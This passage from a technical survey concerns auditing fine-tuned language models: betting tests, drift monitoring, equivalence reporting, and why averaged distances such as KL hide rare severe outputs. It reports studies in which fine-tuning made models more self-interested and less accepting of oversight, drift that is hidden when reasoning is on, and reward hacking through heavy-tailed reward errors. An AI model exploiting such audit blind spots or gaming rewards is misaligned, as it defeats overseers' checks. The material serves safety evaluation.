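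The test by Richter and colleagues avoids this by treating an audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that the two models' scores differ. If the models are the same, no strategy makes money on average, so a large gain is evidence of a change.

For each prompt, a judge gives the base model's response a behaviour score b and the fine-tuned model's response a score b′, both between 0 and 1. A small neural network φ, the test function, converts each score into a number strictly between −½ and ½. The stake is then multiplied by a betting score:

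betting score = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

Here ε is the tolerance. The auditor stops and reports a change when the stake reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the permitted false-alarm rate of 5%. Between batches, the network trains on all the scores so far to improve its bets. It bets on each batch before training on it, so it never bets on results it has already trained on.

The limits on φ keep the betting score above zero, so no single prompt can reduce the stake to zero. The learned distance is the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any network of the chosen type can achieve within these limits. If this distance is at most ε, the average betting score is at most (1 + ε) / exp(ε), which never exceeds 1. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the auditor checks.

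Suppose a judge scores plain answers 0 and answers in another style 1, the tolerance is zero, and the network has learned to convert these scores to +0.2 and −0.2. On about 34% of prompts, the base model answers plainly and model S doesn't, which multiplies the stake by 1.4. On about 15%, the reverse happens and the stake is multiplied by 0.6. On the rest, it hardly changes. The stake therefore typically reaches 20 after roughly 70 prompts. With a severity judge and model R, even the best possible bets would need about 6,100 prompts to reach 20, and the network would have to learn those bets from a handful of severe outputs.

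### Toxicity and the choice of tolerance

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B chat models on harmful answers to remove their safety training, and saved ten checkpoints of each. They scored outputs for toxicity, estimating the share of readers who would find each text toxic. With a tolerance of zero and up to 2,000 samples per test, they detected almost 80% of changes even for the Llama checkpoints closest to the original. Detecting changes in more distant checkpoints took fewer samples.

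When both sets of responses came from the same original model, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models. One of the altered Llama checkpoints, compared with itself, had a rate of 8%, but that was two false alarms in 24 tests and could easily be chance. Adding random noise to the toxicity scores slowed detection but didn't lower the eventual detection rate.

A tolerance above zero is harder to choose, because the learned distance has no everyday meaning. Richter and colleagues took their values from known changes. The distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings was 0.0038, and the distance to a version tuned to refuse less was 0.076. They then tested five versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as translation and writing code, with tolerances across this range. At the low end, the test detected all five every time. Detection fell as the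 tolerance approached each version's own distance from the original. (The learned distance can't exceed total variation, so even the strictest of these tolerances would let model R through.)

Across seven variants of Llama 3, mean toxicity, Wasserstein distance and the learned distance rose together, so mean toxicity alone would have been enough to rank the models. Richter and colleagues point out that this need not always hold, since two score distributions can have the same mean and spread even if one puts about a sixth of its probability in an unsafe range and the other puts none there.

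A tolerance taken from a familiar change can also be too large. In a translation audit, the tolerance was 0.0604, the distance between Llama 3 70B with and without worked examples in its prompt. The examples raised the average translation score by about 50%. With that tolerance, the test found no significant difference between Llama 3 70B without examples and a specialised multilingual model, although the multilingual model's average score was also about 50% higher.

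For two of the altered Llama checkpoints, the estimated distance kept rising as the researchers added prompts, until they had used the whole set. A tolerance estimated from one number of samples may therefore not suit another. The test is also not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, where a rare trigger sets off behaviour that ordinary prompts don't reveal.

### Known doses of harmful training data

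A same-model test can show that a measurement gives zero when nothing has changed, but not that it will detect a real change. Kaplan (2026) therefore created changes of known strength in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%. He then compared each version with the one trained only on correct answers, which separates the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning itself.

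The test had 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model declines resources or influence that its task doesn't need, and 30 about accepting human oversight. Each question came in six paraphrases. The test also included 35 harmful requests. Another language model classified each reply as aligned or not, and Kaplan defined drift as the change in the share of aligned replies.

Each of the 40 combinations of model and settings was run on the questions twice. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. When the classifier scored 600 replies again, it gave 98.5% of them the same label. The classifier accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in the main comparisons, and the models' randomness accounted for 73% to 96%. Asking more questions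 would therefore improve precision far more than using a better classifier.

The smallest detectable drift depended on the model's starting point. Qwen with reasoning on gave the aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest questions, so its answers varied little and the test could detect a drift of about 3 points. Llama and Qwen without reasoning started lower and varied more, so their smallest detectable drifts were about 6.5 to 11 points. For the harmful requests, the smallest detectable drift was between 11 and 23 points, which is too coarse for most purposes.

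A preliminary run shows how an overall score can miss a change. It compared the unmodified Qwen with the version trained only on harmful answers on seven kinds of behaviour. The overall share of aligned replies fell by 2.6 points, with a 95% interval from an 8.2-point fall to a 2.4-point rise, so the change looked like noise. But self-interested behaviour had worsened by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, though the second result was borderline. The overall score weights the seven behaviours equally, so on their own these two changes would lower it by less than 5 points, which a test this small couldn't reliably detect.

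Choosing the two behaviours with the largest changes risks selecting changes that were large partly by chance, so Kaplan wrote new questions for both. With the new questions and reasoning turned on, self-interest fell by 12 points, which was less than before but clearly a real change.

### Drift that appears only with reasoning switched off

Qwen3.5-9B is a reasoning model, but an operator can switch its reasoning off. The table shows the drift on self-interest questions, in percentage points, relative to the version trained on correct answers.

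| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama (no reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | Not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | Not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, it gave an aligned answer 30 percentage points less often. On medical questions outside the training data, it gave harmful answers 2% of the time with reasoning and 42% without. Measurements of the model's internal activity also shifted steadily with the share of harmful data, so the training had changed the model even where its answers with reasoning looked normal.

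In a separate run on the 75% model, 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off mid-argument, hid most of the drift, reducing the measured amount from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots or a stock sentence also seemed to hide some of the drift, though this is less certain. Kaplan found little sign that the model was reaching a bad conclusion in its reasoning and then concealing it. Less than 2% of the replies he checked had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer.

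One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning also moves every version closer to 100% aligned, which leaves less room for differences, but this can't explain a 30-point gap. The unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between servers. The comparisons with reasoning on involved different servers, so small changes in those results mean little. The study covered only two small models, and most doses had a single training run.

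Whatever the explanation, a test with reasoning on gives no assurance about a deployment that shortens or disables reasoning to save money, so an auditor should test both settings.

### Monitoring a model after release

A provider can change a model without telling its users, so some auditors repeat the comparison indefinitely. Leshin and colleagues built a monitor that needs only the ability to send prompts to the model. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and computes an embedding of each response. It then calculates the energy distance from an earlier baseline for each prompt and runs a permutation test on the sum of these distances. Like the betting test, it accumulates evidence over time in a way that permits repeated checks. When the evidence passes a threshold, the monitor records a change and uses the latest responses as the new baseline.

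To validate the monitor, Leshin and colleagues changed a model they hosted themselves. The monitor detected a switch to another model family, a version upgrade, different serving software and lower numerical precision in the first round after each change. It took 18 rounds, or 14,400 requests, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

They also monitored several companies' copies of Moonshot's Kimi K2 model in November 2025. Moonshot's own endpoint showed no changes, while DeepInfra's copy triggered an alarm in nearly every round. The next month, another provider, Parasail, confirmed that an alarm had coincided with a move to different hardware after a failure. So an alarm doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has retrained the model.

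The validation didn't include fine-tuning, but the results of Gao and colleagues suggest that a similar test would often detect it. The monitor would almost certainly miss a change like model R's, because the responses it compares are only a few tokens long and energy distance gives very little weight to rare outputs.

The judge may also change during monitoring. To detect this, Li has the current judge regularly rescore some responses from a fixed set that people have already scored. Changes in the monitored model can't affect these responses, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores shifts, the judge must have changed. In 60 runs where the judge was silently replaced with another version, the method detected every replacement and never attributed it to the monitored model. With a stricter scoring prompt, it correctly identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs. For a single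 before-and-after comparison, it is simpler to save all the responses and have one version of the judge score them together.

### What a report of "no change" must state

A statistically insignificant result may only mean that the test was too small. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model, which stores its weights less precisely to save memory, was as good as the original. None of the researchers making these claims had stated in advance how large a difference would be acceptable, and none had released the individual answers their claims were based on.

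An equivalence test requires evidence for a claim of no change. The auditor sets a margin before collecting data, such as 2 percentage points either way, and claims equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within it. The interval is 90% because the test checks each side separately at the 5% level. The number of questions required depends on churn, the share of questions on which the two models' results differ.

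Churn can be large even when averages are nearly equal. Singh compared two compressed versions of a Qwen model on 1,000 mathematics problems, and their accuracy differed by only 0.58 points. But the second version failed 9.1% of the problems after the first had solved them, and solved 8.5% that the first had failed. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points would take at least 2,730 problems. The intended 80% chance of success actually requires about 3,800, because a chance difference in either direction can push the confidence interval outside the margin. Similarly, the rate of harmful answers in a safety audit could stay the same even if the model had become safer on some prompts and more dangerous on others.

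If nobody set a margin in advance, the auditor can still report how large a change the data rule out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls this an exclusion bound and warns against presenting it as proof of equivalence, since a bound chosen after the fact may be too wide to be useful. Kaplan's drift bounds are exclusion bounds. For the Qwen model trained on 75% harmful answers, with reasoning on, the 90% interval was −2.9 to +0.9 points, which rules out a drift of 3 points or more in that comparison, apart from any difference between servers. For Llama trained on correct advice, the bound was 8.6 points, so Kaplan could say only that he had detected no drift.

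A report of "no change" should state the margin and when the auditor chose it, the confidence interval, the noise floor and the smallest detectable change. It should also list the prompts, the judge version, and the sampling and reasoning settings, and give results, including churn, for each behaviour separately. If the auditor releases the individual responses, others can check the claim or apply a better judge later. For Kaplan's 75% model, the report would have to say that the finding of no detectable drift applied only with reasoning on.

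The margin also has to be small enough for the harm being measured. A margin of 2 percentage points would count the 0.1-point rise in Model R's severe-output rate as "no change", even though that rise means 10,000 more severe outputs a day.

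## Why a small distance can hide a large rise in severe outputs

Even with unlimited samples and no sampling noise, an auditor could overlook model R because its total variation and KL divergence from the base model are far smaller than model S's. Most distances are small for a change like R's because they average over all outputs, and only a tiny share of outputs are severe.

### What a rare output adds to each distance

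Suppose the severe-output rate is r₀ in the base model and k × r₀ in the fine-tuned model. For model R, r₀ is 0.0001 and k is 11. The table shows roughly how much such a rise adds to each distance when both rates are small. In the rows on severity, c is the difference in severity score between a harmless output and a severe one, which is 100 on the scores used so far.

| Distance | What the rise adds | Model R |
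|---|---|---|
| Energy distance on severity | 2 × (k − 1)² × r₀² × c | 0.0002 |
| Total variation | (k − 1) × r₀ | 0.001 |
| KL(fine-tuned‖base) | (k ln k − k + 1) × r₀ | 0.0016 |
| Chi-squared | (k − 1)² × r₀ | 0.0100 |
| Wasserstein distance on severity | (k − 1) × r₀ × c | 0.1 |
| Maximum log-ratio | ln k | 2.398 |

Every formula except the last contains r₀. If the same elevenfold rise started from one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, energy distance would be 100 times smaller, the next four distances would be ten times smaller, and the maximum log-ratio would stay the same.

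Weighting by probability is reasonable in itself, because expected harm is probability multiplied by severity. But total variation and KL leave out severity. A transport distance can include it in the cost c, but c must be large enough to make up for the rarity of severe outputs. For R to be as far from the base model as S, c must be 200 times as large for a severe output as for a style change. If the elevenfold rise started from one in 100,000, that factor would have to be 2,000.

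### Splitting KL into severe and other outputs

A response's probability is the rate of its class, severe or not, multiplied by its share of that class. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the log-ratio between two models splits into a part for the class and a part for the share. Averaging over the fine-tuned model's responses gives the chain rule for KL. With r₁ as the fine-tuned model's severe-output rate,

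KL(total) = two-outcome term + r₁ × KL(severe) + (1 − r₁) × KL(other)

two-outcome term = r₁ ln(r₁ / r₀) + (1 − r₁) ln((1 − r₁) / (1 − r₀))

KL(severe) compares the two models' severe outputs, and KL(other) compares their remaining outputs. The two-outcome term is the KL that remains if a judge records only whether each response is severe.

| Part of the KL (nats) | Model S | Model R |
|---|---|---|
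| Two-outcome term | 0 | 0.001638 |
| Change within severe outputs | 0 | 0 |
| Change within other outputs | 0.0888 | 0.000001 |

All of S's KL comes from changes among outputs that do no severe harm, and over 99.9% of R's comes from the rise in severe outputs. KL adds both kinds of change into one total, so a reader who sees only the total can't tell which kind produced it.

An auditor who knows only the total must therefore allow for all of it being in the two-outcome term. If that term equals S's 0.0888 nats and the base rate is 0.0001, r₁ is 0.0205, or 2.05% of responses. A model would reach this limit by making every severe output 205 times as likely and every other output about 2% less likely. Its total variation from the base model would be about a tenth of S's.

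KL(base‖fine-tuned) sets an even weaker limit on the fine-tuned model's rate of severe outputs. S's value of 0.0834 nats is compatible with a rate of up to 8.1%. The limit is weak because this direction averages over the base model's responses, which are rarely severe, no matter how often the fine-tuned model produces severe outputs.

Starting from a base model that is 100 times safer only about halves the severe-output rate that a KL of 0.0888 nats permits. With a base rate of one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the limit is still 1.07%, because KL depends on the logarithm of the increase.

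The two-outcome term also has a maximum of −ln r₀, when every response is severe. For a base rate r₀ of 0.0001, this is 9.2 nats, so a total KL above that sets no limit on severe outputs. The reasoning models that Kini and colleagues tested had KLs of 19 to 474 nats on ethics and toxicity prompts, which at that base rate would be compatible with severe harm in every response.

### What the distances guarantee about the worst thousandth

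Total variation is the largest change in any event's probability, so it limits the change in the severe-output rate. S's value of 0.2 would allow that rate to reach 20.01%. To guarantee a rise of no more than 0.001, an operator would need a total variation of at most 0.001, and fine-tuning that changed the style of one response in 500 would exceed that limit. A total variation of 0.001 could still make all of the worst 0.1% of outputs severe.

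For Wasserstein distance, the natural quantity to limit is CVaR, or conditional value at risk, which is the average severity among the worst share t of outputs. Prashanth and Bhat (2019), in *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates*, proved that

difference in CVaR ≤ W / t

where W is the Wasserstein distance on severity scores. To see why, line up each model's outputs from the lowest score to the highest. W is the average gap between the two line-ups over all positions. The difference in CVaR is at most the average gap over the top share t. If the whole difference lies in that top share, the average gap there is W / t. *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures* (2023) shows that the worst case reaches this limit, so no general formula can replace t with a larger divisor.

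At t = 0.001, the formula multiplies the distance by 1,000. Model R's distance of 0.1 therefore gives a limit of 100 points, which rules nothing out because the scale has only 100 points. R's CVaR rises by 89 points, the most that the scale allows. A model that turned 10% of its polite answers mildly rude would also have a distance of 0.1 and a limit of 100, but its CVaR at this level would not change.

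A guarantee that CVaR moves by no more than 5 points would require a distance of 0.005 or less. One extra severe output in a sample of 10,000 responses shifts the estimated distance by about 0.01, so an auditor would need a much larger sample to confirm the guarantee.

Order-2 Wasserstein distance gives a better limit, W(2) / √t. At t = 0.001, the limit is 99 points for R and 10 points for the rude model. The limit for R is still useless, but an auditor could now rule out a disaster in the rude model.

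### A tolerance that model R would pass

In the betting test by Richter and colleagues, a small distance leads to a pass. The learned distance between two models' scores is the largest difference in the average of the test function φ, whose values lie strictly between −½ and ½.

If the total variation between two score distributions is v, they share 1 − v of their probability and differ only in the remaining v. The shared part adds the same amount to both averages of φ. On the rest, the averages differ by less than 1, because any two values of φ differ by less than 1. The learned distance is therefore less than v.

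Model R's learned distance is therefore below 0.001 for any judge and any network. The strictest non-zero tolerance that Richter and colleagues used in their toxicity audit was 0.0038, which came from a change in sampling settings. At that tolerance, R counts as unchanged. After 1,000 prompts, the auditor's average stake would fall from 1 to 0.06 or less, and the chance that the stake ever reaches the alarm level of 20 is at most 5%.

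R is far from the limit. A model's severe-output rate could rise from 0.01% to 0.39%, adding 38,000 severe outputs a day, and the model would still be within the tolerance if nothing else changed. At the loosest tolerance, 0.076, the rate could rise by 7.6 percentage points.

The test's result would be correct, because the difference is smaller than the tolerance. The mistake would be applying a tolerance based on a harmless change, such as a new temperature, to a severe harm.

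### A tenfold rise after training on insecure code

Dickson fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code in 2025, and Kaplan reports the results. The misalignment rate was 0.07% for the same models without the fine-tuning and 0.68% with it. (It doubled when the prompt asked for answers in a structured data format.)

If answers are classed only as misaligned or not, the total variation is 0.0061 and the KL is about 0.009 nats. An almost tenfold rise in misaligned answers therefore produces a tenth of the KL that model S's change in style does. This would be too small to notice in the whole-response KL of a real model. Kini and colleagues measured 8.5 nats on news questions after reinforcement learning, roughly 900 times as much.

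If its judge gave only yes-or-no labels, the auditing test would usually miss this rise too at a tolerance of 0.0038. The total variation is above the tolerance, but in a typical run even the best bets would gain less from the difference than they lose to the tolerance. Comparing the two rates directly is much easier, and by the formula for the smallest detectable change, about 1,600 independent responses from each model would be enough.

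An average over models can hide a change concentrated in a few of them, just as an average over outputs can hide a change in a few outputs. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared models trained on insecure code with versions trained on secure code. Of the ten models with two training runs each, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B had significantly worse alignment scores both times. Their average scores fell by between 1.0 and 4.4 points. These scores measure alignment, and not every misaligned answer does severe harm.

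### Catastrophic Goodhart

Rare extremes cause a related problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model trained on people's preferences scores each response. Reward models make errors, and developers rely on the KL penalty to limit their effect. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine whether the penalty protects the true value of responses. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the response's true value and X is the error.

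Whether a small distance can hide a large rise in severe outputs depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, as it does for financial returns. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the base model's scores are heavy-tailed, a model can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

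The proof uses the same two-class split as the chain rule. It raises the total probability of responses that score above t to 10/t, without changing the relative probabilities within either class. The average score then rises by about 10 or more, and the whole KL is the two-outcome term. The table compares a heavy tail, where the probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, with a light one, where it is e⁻ᵗ.

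| Threshold t | New share above t | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain requires less and less KL as the responses become rarer and more extreme, while with the light tail the required KL stays near 10 nats. The argument also applies to scores other than rewards. If harm were heavy-tailed under the base model, a fine-tuned model with almost no KL from it could do any amount of harm on average.

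Kwa and colleagues extended the theorem to models that write token by token and receive a reward for the finished text. If true value is light-tailed, a small KL also keeps the average true value near the base model's. A model can then earn an enormous reward without being any more useful. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

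They also proved that if value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty leads to models of ever higher true value. But the independence assumption seems to fail in practice. In one of their examples, the error is light-tailed and zero on average, yet true value stays low however high the reward gets, because large errors occur only in responses of middling value.

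The theorem shows that catastrophic models exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with an ordinary penalty is more likely to raise reward and KL together. They expect a greater risk when a developer holds KL at a fixed value, because the model can then gain reward by making its rare exploits more extreme while the quality of its ordinary outputs falls.

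Their tests of two open reward models found little sign of heavy tails. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and so did a smaller model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards, using an optimisation method. A model that wrote their best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search therefore did not find the catastrophe, but it covered a minute fraction of the possible texts, and later reward models may behave differently.

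### Replacing KL with a stricter penalty

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a penalty based on Rényi divergence of an order above 1. They prove that limiting this divergence limits the gain in average reward when the reward's tail falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), for some θ above zero. This condition covers many heavy tails but not power laws such as 1/t³. Their bound on the gain stays above zero even when the divergence is zero, so it rules out unlimited gains but doesn't guarantee a small gain when the divergence is small.

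The worked example shows how a higher order can help. Suppose a developer sets each limit just high enough to accept model S. If the severe-output rate starts at 0.01%, the table gives the highest rate that each limit allows.

| Order of Rényi divergence | Model S's value | Highest severe-output rate allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 0.089 | 2.05% |
| 2 | 0.178 | 0.45% |
| 5 | 0.355 | 0.079% |
| Infinity (maximum log-ratio) | 0.525 | 0.017% |

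Model R's rate is 0.11%, so a limit at order 5 can accept Model S and exclude Model R, which no limit on KL can do. However, the higher orders depend on the rare, large ratios that samples are most likely to miss.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a small reward model's scores, raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power to create heavy tails. They evaluated the results with a stronger reward model. With a KL penalty, the stronger reward model's scores rose and then collapsed as the Qwen model moved further from its starting point. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the scores rose and levelled off.

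The heavy tails in that experiment were artificial. Every penalty also had the same coefficient, and because Rényi divergence grows with its order, the higher orders penalised any given change more. This may explain some of the stability. In another experiment, a model searched for token sequences that exploit flaws in a reward model. The reward's upper tail grew heavier under the KL penalty than under the Rényi penalties, even though the scores were not transformed. This makes heavy tails more plausible in practice, but the experiment was a deliberate attack and the reward model was not given the prompts.

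*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) instead calculates the exact maximum reward gain under a KL penalty. This gain depends on the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The result holds for all reward distributions except heavy-tailed ones, for which reward minus penalty has no maximum and so no best model exists.

### When a small distance does limit harm

If severity scores have a ceiling, Pinsker's inequality limits how much average severity can change at a given distance, so a distance that is small enough for the harm being measured is a safeguard. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that a similar limit holds without a ceiling if the base model's scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Mroueh notes that reward models usually have no ceiling. Severity judges usually do have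 one, which makes catastrophic Goodhart impossible for the judged score.

Pinsker's limit is too loose to be useful here. Model S's average severity doesn't change, but the limit allows it to change by 21 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Guaranteeing that the severe-output rate no more than doubles from 0.01% would require a total KL below 0.000039 nats, about 1/2,300 of model S's. Little useful fine-tuning could keep the KL that low.

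Harm can also keep rising after the score reaches its maximum. A judge might give 100 both to advice that could kill one person and to advice that could kill thousands. Kwa and colleagues make the same point about a stock-trading system, which has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one if the developer caps its reward.

Wasserstein distance on severity can give a much tighter limit because it counts only changes in severity. In the worked example, every output that isn't severe scores 0 or 1, so making one severe raises its score by at least 99 points. A distance of 0.1 therefore allows the severe-output rate to rise by at most 0.1 / 99, or about 0.00101, which is very close to R's actual rise. The limit is this tight because no outputs score between 1 and 100. If many scored 99, the same distance could allow 10% of all outputs to cross the threshold.

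A limit on KL is also more useful when it applies separately to the prompts where harm occurs. Suppose again that all severe outputs are responses to desperate users, who send 1% of prompts, and that the base model does severe harm in 1% of those responses. A limit of 0.0888 nats on those prompts alone caps severe harm at 7.5% of the responses to them, or 0.075% of all responses. Model R would fail because it does severe harm in 0.11% of all responses. The same limit on the average over all prompts would allow severe harm in every response to desperate users, or 1% of all responses.

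KL can track a rare failure well if fine-tuning changes little else. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) compared six fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B on the same coding prompt, three trained towards secure code and three towards insecure code. They amplified or reversed each version's changes step by step. As the failure rates rose ten-thousandfold, all six followed roughly the same curve when plotted against KL from the base model. The completions were short, which left little room for unrelated changes. Reichherzer and colleagues warn that in longer completions, changes within the failing and non-failing outputs can distort the relationship between KL and the failure rate.

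## Measures that look at the tail directly

An auditor who reports an overall distance also needs to report at least one measure that depends mainly on the worst outputs. Most such measures come from finance and weather forecasting. The table applies them to the worked example, again with severity scores of 0 for good answers, 1 for rude ones and 100 for severe harm. Model S shares a column with the base model because their severity scores have the same distribution.

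| Measure | Base model and S | Model R | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe-output rate, threshold 100 | 0.01% | 0.11% | How bad the severe outputs are |
| 99.5th percentile | 1 | 1 | Everything beyond the percentile |
| 99.9th percentile | 1 | 100 | Everything beyond the percentile |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 1.99 | 11.89 | Changes outside the worst 1% |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 10.9 | 100 | Changes outside the worst 0.1% |
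| Entropic risk, β = 0.1 | 11.6 | 32.3 | Most changes among mild outputs |
| Expected maximum of 1,000 responses | 10.4 | 67.1 | How many of the responses were severe |

### Rates, ratios and differences

The severe-output rate is the easiest of these measures to convert into a number of incidents. R's rate is 11 times the base model's and 0.1 percentage points higher, which means 10,000 more severe outputs a day for a chatbot with 10 million responses a day. Either the ratio or the difference can mislead on its own. If the rate rose elevenfold from one in a billion, the same chatbot would produce a severe output about every nine days instead of every hundred. A rise from 10% to 10.1% would add 10,000 a day, as in R, but the ratio would be only 1.01. Publishing the rates before and after fine-tuning lets readers calculate both.

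A third option is the scaled rise that Domingues and colleagues use in their benchmark, EMERGE:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

This puts behaviours with very different starting rates on one scale. Before any fine-tuning, Gemma-4-31B already gave deceptive answers to 70% of the deception prompts. Its rate rose by an average of 12 percentage points, which is a shift of about 0.4 because the rate could have risen by only 30 points. But the scaling barely changes the result for rare harms. R's shift is 0.001, the same as the plain difference, which hides the elevenfold increase. Ratios fail elsewhere in the same benchmark. Ministral-3-14B's rate of anti-human answers rose from roughly zero to 46%, which makes the ratio enormous or undefined.

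EMERGE's results also show that averaging over behaviours can hide a change. Gemma-4-31B had the second-smallest average shift of the eight models, at 0.079, but most of that came from deception, and no other behaviour shifted by more than 0.07. Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B had almost the same average shift, at 0.217 and 0.220, but their shifts in sycophancy were 0.005 and 0.116. A severe-output rate that pools several kinds of harm can hide changes in the same way, so an auditor should give a rate for each kind.

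### Quantiles and CVaR

The 99.5th percentile is the lowest score that at least 99.5% of outputs don't exceed. It is 1 for all three models, because severe outputs make up less than 0.5% of each model's outputs. R's 99.9th percentile is 100, but only because its severe-output rate of 0.11% is just above 0.1%. At a rate of 0.09%, nine times the base model's, it would still be 1. The 99.9th percentile also can't distinguish R from a model that did severe harm in 5% of its responses.

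Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, used a percentile to choose among 20 system prompts for a chatbot. They required, with 95% confidence, that at least 92.5% of responses score no more than 0.05 for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. They calculated an upper confidence limit on each prompt's 92.5th percentile from 3,500 user queries and rejected any prompt whose limit was above 0.05. The prompt with the most helpful answers failed, and on new queries its response at that percentile advised a user to sabotage a roller coaster with a bomb. The response at the same percentile from the best prompt that passed was a harmless explanation of a honky-tonk.

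The requirement leaves the worst 7.5% of responses unrestricted, or 750,000 a day in the worked example. R would easily meet a severity limit at the same percentile. The guarantee also covers only queries like those in the sample. For one prompt, ordinary queries gave a limit of 0.00078 on median toxicity, but the median on deliberately hostile queries was 0.00083. That median was below a corrected limit of 0.0154, but the corrected limit was about 19 times as high as the median.

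CVaR takes in what lies beyond the percentile by averaging the scores of the worst share of outputs. The base model's worst 1% consists of its severe outputs, 0.01% of the total, and its rude ones:

(0.0001 × 100 + 0.0099 × 1) / 0.01 = 1.99

For R, the worst 1% of outputs is made up of severe outputs (0.11% of all outputs) and rude ones (0.89%), which gives a CVaR of 11.89. Over the worst 0.1%, R's CVaR is 100, the top of the scale, and it would stay there if severe outputs became more common. Using a smaller share makes CVaR more sensitive to rare harm, but CVaR then reaches its maximum at a lower rate of severe outputs. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that can adjust its caution to any chosen CVaR level, and identifies choosing the level for a particular deployment as an unsolved problem. An auditor can partly avoid the choice by publishing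 CVaR for several shares.

The CVaR estimate also depends on few responses, since the worst 1% of a sample of 1,000 is ten responses. For R, the estimate is about 1 if the sample contains no severe output, about 11 if it contains one, and 21 or more if it contains at least two. Each outcome has a chance of roughly one in three. Measuring much rarer harms requires other methods, such as sampling from deliberately unsafe versions of the model, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues propose in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026).

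Tied scores can also make a tail average include more outputs than intended, because some formulas average every score at or above a percentile. At R's 99.5th percentile, such a formula would average the worst 1.1% of outputs instead of the worst 0.5%, and give 10.9 instead of 22.8.

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) compared 11 models by CVaR over the worst 5% of 901 socially sensitive prompts, or about 45 prompts. Three judge models scored each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability, and a formula combined the results into a harm score H between 0 and 1. Ten of the models had a CVaR between 0.962 and 0.998. The researchers then converted each score to −ln(1 − H), which keeps the order of the responses but stretches the top of the scale. On the new scale, the CVaRs of the same ten models ranged from 3.5 to 8.4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B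 swapped ranks. Stretching the scale also changes the value of a percentile, but it doesn't change how models rank by that percentile.

Abhishek and colleagues argue that averages hide differences in the tail. Their overall results only modestly support this, because ranking the models by average harm gives the same order as ranking them by CVaR, except for one pair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower average than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a higher CVaR (3.78 against 3.50). Abhishek and colleagues recommend sorting models into tiers because some models with adjacent ranks have overlapping confidence intervals. Average and tail may well move together in this comparison because models from different developers differ in many ways, but a fine-tuned model can differ from its base model in the tail alone.

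### Entropic risk and the worst of several responses

Entropic risk uses every output but gives high scores exponentially more weight:

entropic risk = ln(average of exp(β × score)) / β

The measure is close to the average score when β is small and close to the maximum when β is large. At β = 0.01, it is 0.03 for the base model and 0.20 for R. At β = 0.1, the values are 11.6 and 32.3. At β = 1, they are 90.8 and 93.2, so the gap has almost closed, because one severe output in 10,000 is enough to dominate the base model's result. The right β therefore depends on the severity scale and on how rare the harm is. Estimates are also unstable, because at β = 0.1 one severe output carries as much weight as 22,000 harmless ones.

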